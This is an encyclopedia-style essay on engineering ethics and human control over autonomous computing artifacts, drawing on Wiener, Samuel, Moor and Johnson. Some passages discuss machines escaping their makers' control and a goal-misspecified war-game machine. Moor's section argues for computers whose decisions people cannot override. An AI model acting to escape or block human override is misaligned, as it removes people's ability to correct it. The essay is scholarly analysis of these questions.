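# Engineering ethics in computing: human control over complex and autonomous artifacts

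## The claim that engineers must stay in control of what they build

Engineering ethics is the branch of applied ethics concerned with what engineers owe their clients, their employers and the public. In computing, it applies to the people who design, program, test and run computer systems. One position holds that these people are responsible for what their systems do and must keep those systems under control, however complex or autonomous they become. Critics reply that control weakens as systems get faster, start to learn and work without a person operating them. The dispute is older than the term "computer ethics", which came into common use only from the mid-1970s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer and Information Ethics*. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and the computer engineer Arthur Samuel argued about it in the journal *Science* in 1960.

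### A robot on a campus

In September 2023 Trudy Perez, then a 73-year-old parking attendant at Arizona State University, tried to walk behind a six-wheeled food delivery robot that had just crossed in front of her. She says it reversed without warning, hit her lower leg and knocked her down. She is suing the robot's maker, Starship Technologies, and an unnamed remote operator in Arizona. Her complaint alleges that the operator either failed to step in or steered the robot into her path, according to Fox 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong*. Starship denies liability. Its lawyers argue that Perez contributed to the accident and that some of her health problems predate it, according to *Robot nije stao ni nakon pada žene*, a report by the Serbian news outlet Kurir. The first hearing has not yet taken place, and neither side has proved its claims.

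The robot is an *artifact*, which is anything people make for a purpose. In computing, that usually means a program or a machine that a program runs. An artifact's *autonomy* is the degree to which it selects its actions without a person directing or approving each one. The Arizona robot was somewhere in the middle of that scale, since software drove it while, Perez alleges, an employee at another site watched over it. *Full control* over an artifact would mean being able to foresee, direct and stop everything it does that matters. Arizona law sets a lower standard, requiring a company that operates such devices to have an agent who actively monitors the vehicle and can take physical control of it. An agent could fully meet that standard and still fail to foresee a sudden reversal.

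Who is responsible for the injury depends on the sense of "responsible", because the word has several senses that people do not distinguish in ordinary speech.

*Causal responsibility* means having brought an outcome about, whether or not anyone deserves blame. In *Responsibility and Creativity in Engineering*, the philosopher Caroline Whitbeck gives the example of a storm responsible for three deaths. If Perez is right about the reversal, the robot is responsible for her fall in this sense. An artifact can also be causally responsible for an injury without touching the victim. *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that a delivery robot in Estonia entered traffic and caused a collision with a bus that injured nine people.

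*Moral responsibility*, by contrast, means being an appropriate target of praise or blame. Nobody morally blames a storm, and part of the dispute is whether anyone could sensibly blame a robot.

*Role responsibility* consists of the duties a person has because of a job or profession. Within it, Whitbeck distinguishes an engineer's responsibility for public safety from duties that pass entirely to whoever holds the post next, as the task of watching a particular robot passes to the next operator at the end of a shift. She holds that even if the job description required something unethical, the engineer would still have to draw attention to a safety problem. She also points out that such responsibility concerns the future. The engineer has an end to pursue, such as public safety, and must use their expertise to decide how to achieve it, whereas blame concerns something that has already happened.

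*Liability*, finally, is the legal duty to compensate for harm, and it can exist without blame. Perez's lawyers plead both negligence, which requires that somebody was careless, and strict product liability, under which a maker can owe compensation for a defective product even if nobody was careless. A court could therefore order Starship to pay without proof that anyone there did wrong.

### Knowledge and control

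The difficulty lies with responsibility in the moral sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* lists three conditions that philosophers usually set for it. The person should have a causal connection to the outcome, normally including some control over it, must know of and be able to consider the possible consequences, and must be able to choose freely. The first and third conditions both concern what lay in the person's power, so they can be grouped as a control condition, alongside the knowledge condition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* explains that asking what a person must know to deserve blame is different from asking whether she acted freely or had control. For example, an operator who watches the robot reverse while her screen is frozen knows what is happening but can't control it.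 Another operator may have a working brake, and so a sort of control, but not know that the robot is reversing because she is looking at a different one.

The two conditions are harder to meet when an artifact is autonomous. The more it selects its own actions, the less its makers direct any one of them and the harder it is for them to predict which action it will select. This weakens the case for blaming the makers. On the traditional view, the artifact cannot be blamed either, because only humans have the intentions that blame presupposes. If all of this reasoning holds, no one is morally responsible for Perez's injury.

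Anyone who accepts the premises but dislikes the conclusion can avoid it by insisting that engineers must never lose control of what they build. Much of this position's appeal is that if engineers always have full control, the two conditions always hold and someone is always answerable.

But there is a second way out, because "control" leaves open what the person has to control, and when. People at Starship controlled the design of the software, the tests before release, the arrangements for supervision and the decision to run the robots among pedestrians, even if nobody there controlled the reversal in the second it happened. Perez alleges that the company was using the campus as a testing ground for its self-driving technology. Control over those earlier choices may be enough for moral responsibility if the people who made them could have foreseen roughly this kind of harm at the time.

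Much then depends on what counts as foreseeable, and Whitbeck's account shows that this changes. Nobody intends cars to collide, but collisions are predictable, so automotive designers now treat reducing the injuries they cause as part of their job. Engineers have also come to ask whether a device will be safe under common misuse (her example is children playing house in clothes dryers) and under the shortcuts that its design encourages maintenance crews to take. Her hardest example is a hospital patient, recovering from a heart attack, with an electrocardiograph plugged into one wall and a heart-pressure catheter plugged into the opposite one. In the next room, a janitor plugged in a vacuum cleaner that had a near short. Current flowed through the ground wire and killed the patient. Nobody controlled the combination of devices, though each may have been under somebody's control. The death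 showed that medical devices needed a standard for electrical grounding, and a designer who ignored the problem afterwards would be much easier to blame than one who had missed it before. Whitbeck acknowledges that engineers can foresee only so much, and that this limits how well they can secure the public's safety.

### Where the position got its description

The wording about full control comes from two computer scientists who do not hold the position, Dodig Crnkovic and Çürüklü of Mälardalen University in Sweden. *Robots* (2012) divides the ethics of robots between two fields. Engineering ethics puts responsibility on the engineers, "hoping that they will retain full control over the artifacts", even if these become very complicated or act largely by themselves. Machine ethics tries to build ethical constraints or ethical reasoning into the artifact itself. Dodig Crnkovic and Çürüklü list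 five works as the most prominent representatives of engineering ethics within computing: Moor (1985), Johnson (1994), Mitcham (1995), Bynum and Rogerson (2004), and Johnson and Miller (2006).

This description comes from critics of the approach it describes. Dodig Crnkovic and Çürüklü argue for machine ethics. They want engineers to build a limited, functional kind of morality into robots, and they present engineering ethics as the older approach that falls short. They quote no passage in which any of the five works demands full control. They also chose the word "hopes" themselves, and saying that a field hopes engineers will keep control hints that it has no plan if they lose it.

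James Moor, a philosopher who asked which decisions people may hand over to a computer, is on the list for a 1985 article and also among the pioneers of machine ethics for a 2006 article, so the two headings evidently group writings rather than people. Deborah Johnson fits the part of the description about responsibility, since she argues that responsibility stays with people because computers have no intentions of their own. That argument does not settle whether she also asks for full control.

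The label "engineering ethics within computing" is also loose. In *Engineering Ethics and Computer Ethics*, O'Connell and Herkert write that the two subjects developed separately and in parallel in the United States, with only some individuals contributing to both. By their account, engineering ethics grew out of engineers' own practice, while much of computer ethics came from collaboration with outsiders such as philosophers and lawyers, and the standard engineering ethics textbooks of the time gave computers little special attention. The label is therefore a heading that Dodig Crnkovic and Çürüklü placed over several authors, not the name of a school with an agreed doctrine.

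### One sentence, two claims

Their sentence joins two independent claims. The *responsibility claim* is that people, never artifacts, are morally responsible for what artifacts do, and so may be praised or blamed for it. The *control claim* is that engineers must keep full control of their artifacts, however complex or autonomous.

One can hold that engineers are responsible for what they build without holding that they must control it. A pharmacist who sells a drug with a rare and unpredictable side effect does not control what it does in a given patient's body, but she may still have to answer for selling it without a warning. For computing, Dodig Crnkovic and Çürüklü themselves quote the first of a set of rules that an international committee was drafting under the lead of the computer scientist Keith Miller. Under this rule, people who design, develop or deploy a computing artifact are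 morally responsible for it and for its foreseeable effects, and they share this responsibility with others who do the same or who knowingly use the artifact. The rule bases responsibility on having made or deployed the artifact and having been able to foresee the effect, and it does not mention control. Miller, who is on the list as co-author of Johnson and Miller (2006), has therefore put his name to a statement of responsibility that requires much less than full control.

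The critics hold nearly the same combination of views. Dodig Crnkovic and Çürüklü think that an artifact could bear functional responsibility, meaning responsibility for an assigned task within a larger system, and to that extent they reject the word "never" in the responsibility claim. Yet they insist that an artifact's responsibility cannot reduce the engineers' responsibility at all. They also expect the behavior of advanced robots to be partly emergent, so engineers will have to test it in real situations and improve it over many rounds. In their view, then, engineers remain responsible for machines whose behavior they could not fully predict.

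The "must" in the claim that engineers must stay in control of what they build can mean two things. It may express confidence that competent engineers will manage to keep control of whatever they build. Evidence that engineers lose control of their machines counts directly against that. It may also mean that engineers should not build, or at least not release, what they cannot fully control. The same evidence does not refute this restriction, but it does imply that the restriction would rule out a growing number of useful machines. A person who reads "must" in this second way can accept every fact the critics raise and conclude that the machines should stay in the laboratory.

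### Wiener and Samuel in 1960

Dodig Crnkovic and Çürüklü call it a misconception that intelligent artifacts essentially do what people have programmed them to do, and think this is true only of very simple ones. Wiener, the MIT professor who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), had attacked nearly the same belief half a century earlier. In 1950 he worried that some people would use machines to control others, and he described the machines as "helpless by themselves" in a passage that *The history of digital ethics* (2025) reprints. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he asked whether people could control the machines.

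Wiener rejected the popular assumption that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. He also rejected the conclusion many people drew from it, that a machine must always remain open to human interference. He granted that people can, in principle, come to understand any machine they build, but argued that they may do so long after the machine has finished its task, when it is too late to prevent harm.

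Wiener's evidence came from programs that play checkers. The simplest kind gives fixed numerical weights to factors such as pieces won and freedom of movement, scores each legal move, and plays the one with the highest score. A learning program periodically reviews the record of past games, works out which weights would have corresponded best to winning, and then uses those weights. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, such programs could clearly outplay the people who had programmed them, and so they "escape from the completely effective control of the man who has made them".

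This is weaker evidence of lost control than it sounds, because a programmer who fails to foresee the machine's moves at checkers can still pull the plug. Wiener had a separate argument that people may lose the power to stop a machine in time. Human intervention depends on feedback, since a person has to notice that something is going wrong before acting on it. A machine that handles its data faster than people can follow may leave them not knowing when to turn it off until it is too late. He compared this to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles may be perfectly sound but he cannot stand because no signal tells him what position his body is in. His industrial example was a bottle factory that runs on a program for maximum output. The owner can switch it off at any time, but he may go bankrupt on unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

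Wiener also thought that part of the problem would remain at any speed. People want a machine to be intelligent so that it can help them, but they also want it to obey. He compared this to slavery, in which masters wanted both from the same person: "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." If he was right, the control claim, which covers machines "however autonomous", becomes harder to satisfy as machines become more useful. He advised that where people cannot efficiently interfere with a running machine, they should be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. He imagined a learning machine that trains on war games in order to direct a real war. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points and sacrifice the country.

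Samuel replied in *Science* that September. He worked for IBM and had written the best-known learning checkers program, the kind of machine on which Wiener had based his case. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that apart from the occasional malfunction "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions it seems to show, he argued, are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones that the machine derives from them by rules the programmer specified. In his view, anyone who thought otherwise had to believe either in magic or that the human will is also an illusion.

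This is a strong reply to the question of who answers for a machine, because if every intention in the machine leads back to a person, so does the blame. It is much weaker against Wiener's argument about control. An intention that follows by rule from the programmer's own may still be one the programmer never thought of, and tracing it back afterwards does not stop the machine in time. Samuel's explanation of his program's success even supports Wiener here. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), written for *Fortune*, reports Samuel's view that the program beat him by no method unknown to man, but did in a few seconds an analysis that would take a man years. Samuel took this as proof that there was nothing mysterious in the machine, but Wiener had been worrying about just this difference in speed.

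Samuel's confidence also depended on people's understanding. He told Burck that a machine would do nothing until people had shown it how to proceed, and that their control over a mechanical brain would grow as they understood thinking better. He acknowledged one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain that would act independently of its makers. Researchers were already building small devices that strengthened their own connections after a successful response, including the Perceptron, an ancestor of today's neural networks. Samuel thought anyone copying the brain this way was about as likely as every American having a coronary on the same night. He assumed that engineers would have to understand a capability before they could build it. Engineers who train a neural network do not write the rules it ends up following, so his assumption does not hold for their work.

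Samuel never changed his mind about Wiener. In draft comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) approved of a 1952 sentence tracing the dangers of machines to human stupidity and shortcomings, but he called Wiener's later warnings "almost paranoid". He complained that people who followed Wiener were attacking the computer for man's failings. Wiener hardly does that in the 1960 article. In his examples of the bottle manufacturer and the war game, he criticizes the people who set the machine going, who ask for the wrong thing and find out too late.

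## Moor on which decisions may be handed to a computer

In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, Moor (1979) used Samuel's checkers program to show that computers already make decisions in a full sense of the word, then asked which decisions people should keep for themselves. Moor had taught philosophy at Dartmouth College since 1972. According to Daily Nous' *James Moor (1942-2024)* (2024), he became known as one of the founding fathers of computer ethics for a 1985 paper, which is the one on Dodig Crnkovic and Çürüklü's list. The 1979 paper deals more directly with control, and in it Moor denies that people must always be able to override a computer.

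### What counts as a decision

Moor separates two senses of "making a decision". In the narrow sense, it means only arriving at a choice, as when someone told to pick any card picks one. In the broad sense, it includes finding out what the options are, weighing them, and selecting one on that basis. A skeptic might grant that computers, like a tossed coin, can decide in the narrow sense but not in the broad one.

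The checkers program is Moor's counterexample. At the time, nobody knew a method that guaranteed at least a draw at checkers. Samuel estimated that exploring every line of play would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices of move, which would take 10²¹ centuries at three choices per billionth of a second. So the program looked only a few moves ahead and relied on its learned scoring formula, and it still beat a champion. Moor calls this a paradigm of decision making, even though the program only evaluates a polynomial. He argues that a human player could choose her moves with the same formula, much more slowly, and would still be deciding. He also thinks that deciding need not be conscious, since drivers in heavy traffic make complicated decisions while thinking about something else.

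Moor rejects the objection that people make the decisions and merely use computers to do it. He distinguishes the *ability* to make a decision from the *power* to make it, which comes from being in the right position and having the authority. Many Americans may be able to make presidential decisions, but only one at a time has the power, because the voters conferred it under the Constitution. The voters use the president to make decisions, but the president still makes them. People can delegate decisions to computers in the same way, and Moor wants them to recognize that "to delegate decision making power is to delegate control."

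Wiener describes people losing control of a machine because it outplays them or works too fast for them to follow, while Moor describes them giving control away. Both can happen at once, and a company may well delegate more than it realizes. But on Moor's account, somebody chose to let the computer decide and can be asked why. The rest of his paper is about how to make that choice well.

### Judging whether a computer is competent

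Moor thought that a computer's competence should be judged by evidence, and that for most kinds of decision there was not yet enough. He sided neither with Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two pioneers of artificial intelligence who had asserted in 1958 that machines would cover the same range of problems as the human mind "in the visible future", nor with the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had concluded that further significant progress was extremely unlikely. He pointed to DENDRAL, a program that was comparable to the best chemists at inferring molecular structures from mass spectrometer data, but only for certain families of molecules. In most of chemistry it performed like a novice or worse.

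How to test competence depends on the standards that apply. Under *clear standards*, every decision, or series of decisions, is either correct or incorrect. After enough races, for example, one can judge a bettor by his record, whether or not he can explain his picks. Under *fuzzy standards*, some decisions are hard to classify as correct or incorrect, so the record is less useful and the reasons matter more. One can judge a professor's grading by asking her why a particular essay got a B, since her grades can't be tallied as correct or incorrect. Even in checkers, which has clear standards, Moor wanted a substantial record against a variety of opponents rather than one victory over a champion.

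Moor's example for fuzzy standards is MYCIN, a program that recommended drugs for hospital patients with bacterial infections, often before the laboratory had positively identified the bacteria. It prompted the physician for test results, allergies, the state of the kidneys and liver, and the site of the infection. It applied more than 200 rules, each linking a set of conditions to a conclusion or an action. Because it worked by rules, it could show the physician why it needed a piece of information or how it had reached its advice, so the physician could check its reasoning without knowing its overall record. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found its therapy recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases.

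That figure is hard to interpret. Moor notes that experts disagree about some therapies, so a good physician might not have scored 100% either, and he gives no figure for physicians to compare it with. But he needs MYCIN only to support the more modest claim that people can evaluate a computer's competence even where there is no agreed list of right answers, and the program's explanations are enough to establish that.

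People judge each other's competence by performance, and Moor thinks good enough performance by a computer would support the same inference, without anyone having to look inside it. He still recommends studying the program during development, because a program that generally performs well may have hidden bugs. But he expects that a computer that decides better than people will very probably do so on a different basis. A physician who trusts MYCIN for its record and its explanations already has less than full control, because they can expect good advice on the whole and still have no idea what it will recommend next.

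### Weizenbaum's objection

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, thought a computer's competence was irrelevant to whether it should make certain decisions. In a passage that Moor quotes, he called it a "monstrous obscenity" even to ask what a judge or a psychiatrist knows that people cannot tell a computer. He conceded that computers might sometimes reach "correct" decisions in such matters, but always on bases that no human being should accept. He saw computers as outsiders to human affairs, much as a person can be an outsider to another culture.

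Moor replies that this confuses lack of information with lack of competence. A physician from outside may make better medical decisions than anyone in the community she is visiting, and a computer may be very good at treating infections even though it never catches one. He also finds Weizenbaum's word "bases" unclear. It could mean the computer's internal workings or the reasons it could offer, and Moor thinks Weizenbaum has not shown that either must be unacceptable. Moor argues that a computer could conceivably support its rulings with detailed precedents and a superb theory of justice.

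Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue in *Justifiability and AI* that algorithms can produce explanations of a model's outputs, but that justifying a decision takes moral reasoning, which they are skeptical of automating. They argue that the facts used to train a model cannot determine which ethical principle to put first. This affects the computer judge but hardly affects MYCIN, which took its criteria from medical experts. They qualify part of their conclusion with "at least at present", which leaves some room for Moor, who claimed only that a computer judge was conceivable.

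Moor's reply does not answer one version of Weizenbaum's objection. *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) argues that in some cases a decision by something non-human would itself be an injustice, even if human experts agreed it was right. On this view, when a person's life or liberty is at stake, respect for human dignity requires a moral agent to own the decision. Better reasons from the computer would not meet this objection, because it concerns who decides. Moor could treat being judged by a person as one of the things people value and weigh it against the others. That probably gives the objection too little weight when a defendant is being sentenced, but it seems about right for a patient with a dangerous infection, because letting her die of a human physician's worse choice is hard to see as respect for her dignity.

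### The three maxims, and the case against an override

Moor considers three general rules for limiting computers and rejects them all, though he finds each plausible at first. One is that computers should never make decisions that people want to make. He grants that a computer that decided which shoe a person should put on first would be a meaningless intrusion, however competent it was. But if computers made certain medical decisions far better than people and saved many lives, he thinks that would outweigh the pleasure and freedom of deciding for oneself.

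Another is that computers should never make decisions that people can make more competently. Moor's counterexamples are certain kinds of factory work and prolonged space travel, which can be so boring or dangerous that it would be better to accept somewhat worse decisions from computers than to make people do the work.

The last maxim is that computers should never make decisions that people cannot override. Moor considers it the most reasonable of the maxims, and it is the closest to the control claim. He answers it by imagining that when people drive, accidents kill tens of thousands, injure hundreds of thousands and cause millions of dollars in property damage. When computers drive, they meet people's transportation needs more efficiently, with far fewer deaths and injuries, but the accident rate soars when people override the computers' driving decisions. Moor argues that there would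 then be a persuasive moral and prudential case for letting the computers drive and for making it impossible, at least in practice, for people to override them.

The argument succeeds in refuting the word "never", because one possible case is enough. It is harder to apply to real cars because of the supposition about overrides. People tend to grab the wheel when something already looks wrong, so accidents would be more common after overrides even if every override helped. In 1,000 emergencies, for example, the computer might crash 100 times if left alone, while passengers who took over might crash 60 times. The accident rate after an override would be 6%, far higher than on an ordinary trip, yet the overrides would have prevented 40 crashes. To justify removing the steering wheel, one would have to compare what people did with what the computer would have done in the same situations, and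 also rule out intermediate arrangements, such as letting passengers brake but not steer. How well people override machines is an empirical question, and Moor would have wanted it treated as one.

The same reasoning applies to the robot in Arizona. A remote operator can fail to step in or steer the robot into someone, but can also prevent accidents that nobody hears about. On Moor's approach, whether to keep the override depends on how these failures compare with the accidents prevented over all the robots' trips. Arizona's requirement of an agent who can take physical control could be revised on the same evidence.

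Moor thinks people should give up the power to stop an artifact where using that power does more harm than good, so he does not hold the control claim in full.

Moor's concession is limited, however. Locking passengers out of the controls prevents them from reversing a particular driving decision, but the manufacturer can still recall the cars and a legislature can still ban them. Moor does not distinguish between reversing a single decision and withdrawing the computer from use, but his position depends on the difference. He holds that people must keep asking whether a computer is fit to decide, and there would be little point in asking if nobody could act on finding that it was unfit.

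### What people keep

Moor replaces the maxims with what he calls an instrumental view, on which people should use a computer to make a decision when that serves their goals and values better than the alternatives. This leads him to his single prohibition, that computers should never decide what people's basic goals and values should be, or the priorities among them. By "basic" he means that there are no further goals by which to evaluate them. His examples include promoting human life and happiness, reducing suffering, and searching for truth. He wants to rule out a computer that decides to promote the welfare of computers at human expense, or to treat inconsistency as the mark of good reasoning.

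This resembles Wiener's advice to be sure of the purpose one puts into a machine. Moor admits that the prohibition does not limit computers much, because people rarely decide to change their basic values.

Moor's prohibition may not limit computers' autonomy much. The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig has argued that a fully autonomous artificial intelligence would be able to change its own goals, guided by its values. If so, the prohibition might rule out full autonomy. But in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, Dennis (2020) disputes the idea that an agent with an unchanging goal cannot be fully autonomous. If Dennis is right, a machine could choose all its own actions and still keep the ultimate goal people gave it.

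Moor is stricter about responsibility than about control. The computers he has in mind are not persons. They are causally responsible for their decisions but not morally or legally responsible, and he observes that one cannot sue a computer. Others start from similar premises and conclude that computers should not make important decisions. *Responsibility and Automated Decision Making* (Blog of the APA, 2023) discusses an IBM rule against letting computers make high-stakes decisions, and describes an applicant who gains nothing by blaming the computer that assessed him and may not know whom else to petition. Moor concludes that people remain responsible after they delegate. Whenever a computer makes decisions, they must keep asking how competent it is, how anyone has demonstrated this, and why, given their basic values, a computer should make this decision rather than a person.

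Moor expected economic pressure to discourage people from asking either question. He imagines a company spokesman announcing that a computer has decided to lay off 20% of the workforce, when it only identified the 20% with the least seniority. The managers made the decision and used the computer to avoid blame, which would have become clear if someone had asked what the computer was competent to do.

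### Calculations that nobody can inspect

Moor's 1985 paper, *What Is Computer Ethics?*, made those questions look harder to answer. It traces the ethical problems of computing to what Moor calls *logical malleability*. People can shape a computer to do anything they can describe in terms of inputs, outputs and the logical operations connecting them. Computers therefore keep giving people new things they can do, often before there is any policy on whether or how to do them. Moor calls this lack a *policy vacuum*. The concepts are often unclear too. To decide how the law should protect a program, for instance, people must first settle whether a program is more like a text, a process or an idea that nobody can own.

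Moor adds that most of what a computer does is invisible to its users, and he distinguishes three kinds of invisibility. One is *invisible abuse*, which is deliberate. For example, a programmer at a bank set the computer to pay the fractions of a cent left over from rounding interest into his own account, which would be very hard to notice without access to the program.

*Invisible programming values* can arise without any bad intention. American Airlines promoted a reservation service, SABRE, that had a built-in bias toward American's flights, and Braniff Airlines sued, claiming the bias had contributed to its financial troubles. But even a programmer who wants to be fair has to choose whether to list airlines alphabetically and how many flights to show at once. Moor compares writing a program to building a house, because every specification leaves the builder something to decide.

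Programmers sometimes make decisions without noticing. The operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant trained on a computer that simulated malfunctions, including ones that depended on others. The commission that investigated the accident there found that the computer could not simulate several independent malfunctions at once, which is what the operators had faced. Programmers corrected the simulator shortly after the accident.

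Moor finds *invisible complex calculation* perhaps the most disturbing kind of invisibility. It is also the most damaging to full control, because it would remain even if everyone were honest and careful. In 1976 mathematicians at the University of Illinois used computers to prove that four colors are enough to color any map so that no neighboring areas match. They divided the problem into thousands of cases, and checking them took more than a thousand hours of computer time. People can understand the program and examine any part of the calculation, but in practice they cannot examine all of it, so understanding a program does not guarantee understanding what it computes.

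According to the 1979 paper, this need not matter, because a good enough record justifies trust in a computer that nobody has looked inside. That works for driving and for infections, where there are thousands of cases. Moor's 1985 example is the use of computers in deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons. Computers are fallible, and there may be no time to confirm their assessment, but deciding without them may be even more dangerous. Nobody can compile a record of correct launches. Simulated attacks might substitute for real ones, but a simulation covers only the situations that somebody thought to include, a problem that Three Mile Island illustrates.

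Moor suggests that computers themselves can help, because they are good at finding and displaying hidden information, but he recognizes that people do not always know where to direct them. He leaves the question of when to trust invisible calculations to computer ethics, and does not demand that people stop relying on what they cannot inspect.

### Can people keep values out of a computer's decisions?

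Deborah Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, takes Moor's conclusion to be that computers should never choose human values and goals. She objects that this restriction is impossible to keep, because of the nature of values and the way they are intertwined in computer decision making. If she is right, letting a computer make important decisions breaks Moor's rule.

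Moor's obvious defense is that his claim is only about basic values. *Owning Decisions* describes a recruiter, Susan, who wants gender balance and diversity in her hiring but sometimes puts team spirit or specialist skills first, and who likes a good work ethic but is wary of workaholics. A program that ranked applicants for her would have to weigh these things, so it would contain value judgments. But none of these values is an ultimate norm in Moor's sense. Team spirit, for example, can be justified by something further, such as the happiness of the people on the team. Johnson can therefore be right that computer decisions involve values throughout, even if basic values remain a matter for people.

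The defense is weaker for the other half of the prohibition, which covers priorities among basic values. A computer that drives has to weigh the passengers' time against the risk of killing someone, and a program that recommends drugs has to weigh the chance of a cure against the harm the drug may do. If making such trade-offs counts as deciding priorities, Moor has prohibited uses of computers that he defends. He can avoid this only if people set the priorities beforehand and the computer just applies them. But his comparison with building a house implies that people never specify everything. In a conventional program, at least a person fills the gaps, perhaps without noticing, but in a program that learns, the training may fill them. Samuel's program set its own weights, which was harmless because they served only to win at checkers. A driving program that learned how to weigh delay against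 danger would have set a priority that Moor reserved for people.

One response is to widen the prohibition. *What machines shouldn't do* argues that machines should not make evaluations, partly because they lack the necessary moral agency and partly because evaluating would enable them to change people's values. This avoids the difficulty with the word "basic", but it would probably also rule out the program that ranks Susan's applicants, and much else that Moor was willing to judge by results.

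Moor could instead limit his prohibition to ultimate norms and, for everyday trade-offs, rely on people's continuing responsibility to ask about values. That fits his general approach better. It also requires more of people than he acknowledged in 1979, when he thought good performance could be enough without examining how the program makes its decisions. People cannot tell from a low accident rate how a driving program weighs saving a passenger five minutes against the risk to a pedestrian, and somebody would have to find that out before deciding whether to accept the trade-off.

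## Johnson on why responsibility stays with people

Moor held that people remain responsible for a decision after they delegate it to a computer, but he said little about why the computer could not take over some of that responsibility. Deborah Johnson, a philosopher at the University of Virginia, addressed this question in a textbook and a series of papers. She wrote or co-wrote two of the five works that Dodig Crnkovic and Çürüklü list under engineering ethics, the 1994 edition of her textbook *Computer Ethics* and Johnson and Miller's *A dialogue on responsibility, moral agency, and IT systems* (2006). The latter is a five-page dialogue in the proceedings of a computing conference, which is an unlikely place to set out a doctrine that engineers must keep full control.

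Johnson's later argument grows from an idea in the next edition of the textbook, from 2001. In an excerpt, *Sorting Out the Uniqueness of Computer-Ethical Issues*, she writes that "ethical issues are always about human beings", meaning their interests, their conflicts and the harm they suffer. Computers change the *instrumentation* of human action, the physical events by which people get things done. Someone alone in a room can now press a few keys and launch a virus that disrupts thousands of lives. This is still a human action, even though nobody could have done it before computers.

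This does not yet show that only people can be responsible, because an issue can concern people without anyone being responsible for it. The three deaths in Whitbeck's storm are a human matter, for example, but nobody is to blame for them. Calling the computer an instrument can also suggest that it adds nothing of moral interest, as if only the user's state of mind mattered.

Johnson and the philosopher Thomas Powers corrected that impression in 2005. They described *technological moral action*, which a user, a system's designers and the system itself carry out together, and they counted developers, programmers and testers among the designers. They drew on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's analysis of the senses of responsibility, but complained that it had misled people into thinking they could assign responsibility just by looking at what humans freely and intentionally did. Suppose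 a nurse sets a drug pump to ten times the right dose because the display hides the decimal point. Investigators who consider only what the nurse meant to do will conclude that the nurse was careless. They have to examine the display before they can identify the people who designed and tested it. On this view, a system's complexity is a reason to look for more people who are responsible.

### Why a computer system is not a moral agent

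Johnson gave her fullest argument in *Computer systems* (2006). She starts from five conditions that behavior must meet to count as action. First, the agent has internal mental states, such as beliefs and desires, that include an "intending to act". Second, the agent does something outwardly. Third, the internal states cause the outward behavior. Fourth, the behavior has an effect. Fifth, the effect falls on someone it can help or harm.

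Johnson grants that computers meet most of the conditions for moral agency. A program's internal states can cause it to light up a screen or send a signal, and if the signal turns off a life support machine, a patient dies. But she thinks computers lack the necessary mental states, above all the intention to act. In her example, two men, John and Jack, have the same beliefs and desires about Mary. Both think she is about to do something reprehensible, want to stop her, and see a gun, but only John picks it up and fires. Johnson explains the difference by John's intention to act, which Jack never formed, and traces this to the men's freedom. She thinks moral responsibility makes no sense without such freedom, just as it makes no sense for a sneeze.

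Her whole argument can be set out as follows.

1. Behavior counts as action, and so invites moral praise or blame, only if its causes include an intention to act that the agent freely formed.
2. Computer systems have no such intentions of their own.
3. Therefore no computer system, by itself, is a moral agent.
4. Computer systems do have a kind of purposefulness, which designers build into them and users activate.
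5. What people build a system to do, and how it does it, makes a moral difference to the world.
6. Therefore computer systems are moral entities, though not moral agents.

Johnson calls this purposefulness "intentionality", meaning that a system is poised to turn certain inputs into certain outputs. The designer of a search engine does not specify every result, but decides how the engine gets from a query to a list of results. A stick also turns inputs into outputs, since it moves when someone pushes it, but nobody designed it to. Moral philosophers have tended to group machines with sticks as things that merely obey the laws of nature, and Johnson thinks they have therefore overlooked the moral character of machines.

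The weakest part of the argument is the claim that computers have no free intentions. Defenders of artificial moral agents point to neural networks, which learn to behave in ways that their programmers neither specified nor understand. They suggest that if human freedom consists in not being wholly determined, such machines may have it too. Johnson replies that people and computers have very different bodies, and that we have no way of knowing whether the two kinds of unpredictability are alike in the morally relevant way. That may well be so, but it supports only the conclusion that nobody knows whether a computer could be free, which is much weaker than Johnson's conclusion that computer systems "can never be" autonomous moral agents.

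Many philosophers would also reject the idea of freedom that both sides rely on here. Compatibilists hold that a person can act freely even if every event has a sufficient cause, so long as she acts for reasons that are really her own. They would ask whether a machine could ever have reasons of its own, and it would hardly matter to them whether a neural network is deterministic.

Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, argue that a robot could not be morally responsible even if it had every capacity that moral agency requires, because of how it came to have those capacities. They rely on the philosopher Alfred Mele's account of autonomy, in which an agent's history matters as well as its present abilities. For example, two employees might think alike and be equally devoted to their company, but one became devoted over twenty years of working there,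 while the other had her devotion installed overnight, without her consent, by a procedure that erased what she used to care about. It seems unfair to hold the second employee responsible for what her new devotion leads her to do. Hakli and Mäkelä argue that robots, as products of engineering, have a history that undermines responsibility in the same way.

This gives Johnson's conclusion a firmer basis, since it would hold even if engineers one day built a machine with real intentions. But the overnight procedure is wrong partly because it destroys values the woman already had, and a new robot has none to destroy, which weakens the comparison. A robot doesn't choose its design, but people don't choose their genes or upbringing either. The argument is convincing for a robot whose engineers fixed its goals at the factory, but less so for one that has spent years revising its goals in light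 of its own experience. To extend the argument to that robot, one would need to explain how engineering an agent differs from raising one.

### Designer, artifact and user

Johnson traces the purposefulness behind any use of a computer to a triad: the intentionality of the designer, the artifact, and the user. She introduces the triad with a simpler machine, a landmine. Soldiers bury it during a battle, and many years later it kills a child who steps on it while playing in the field.

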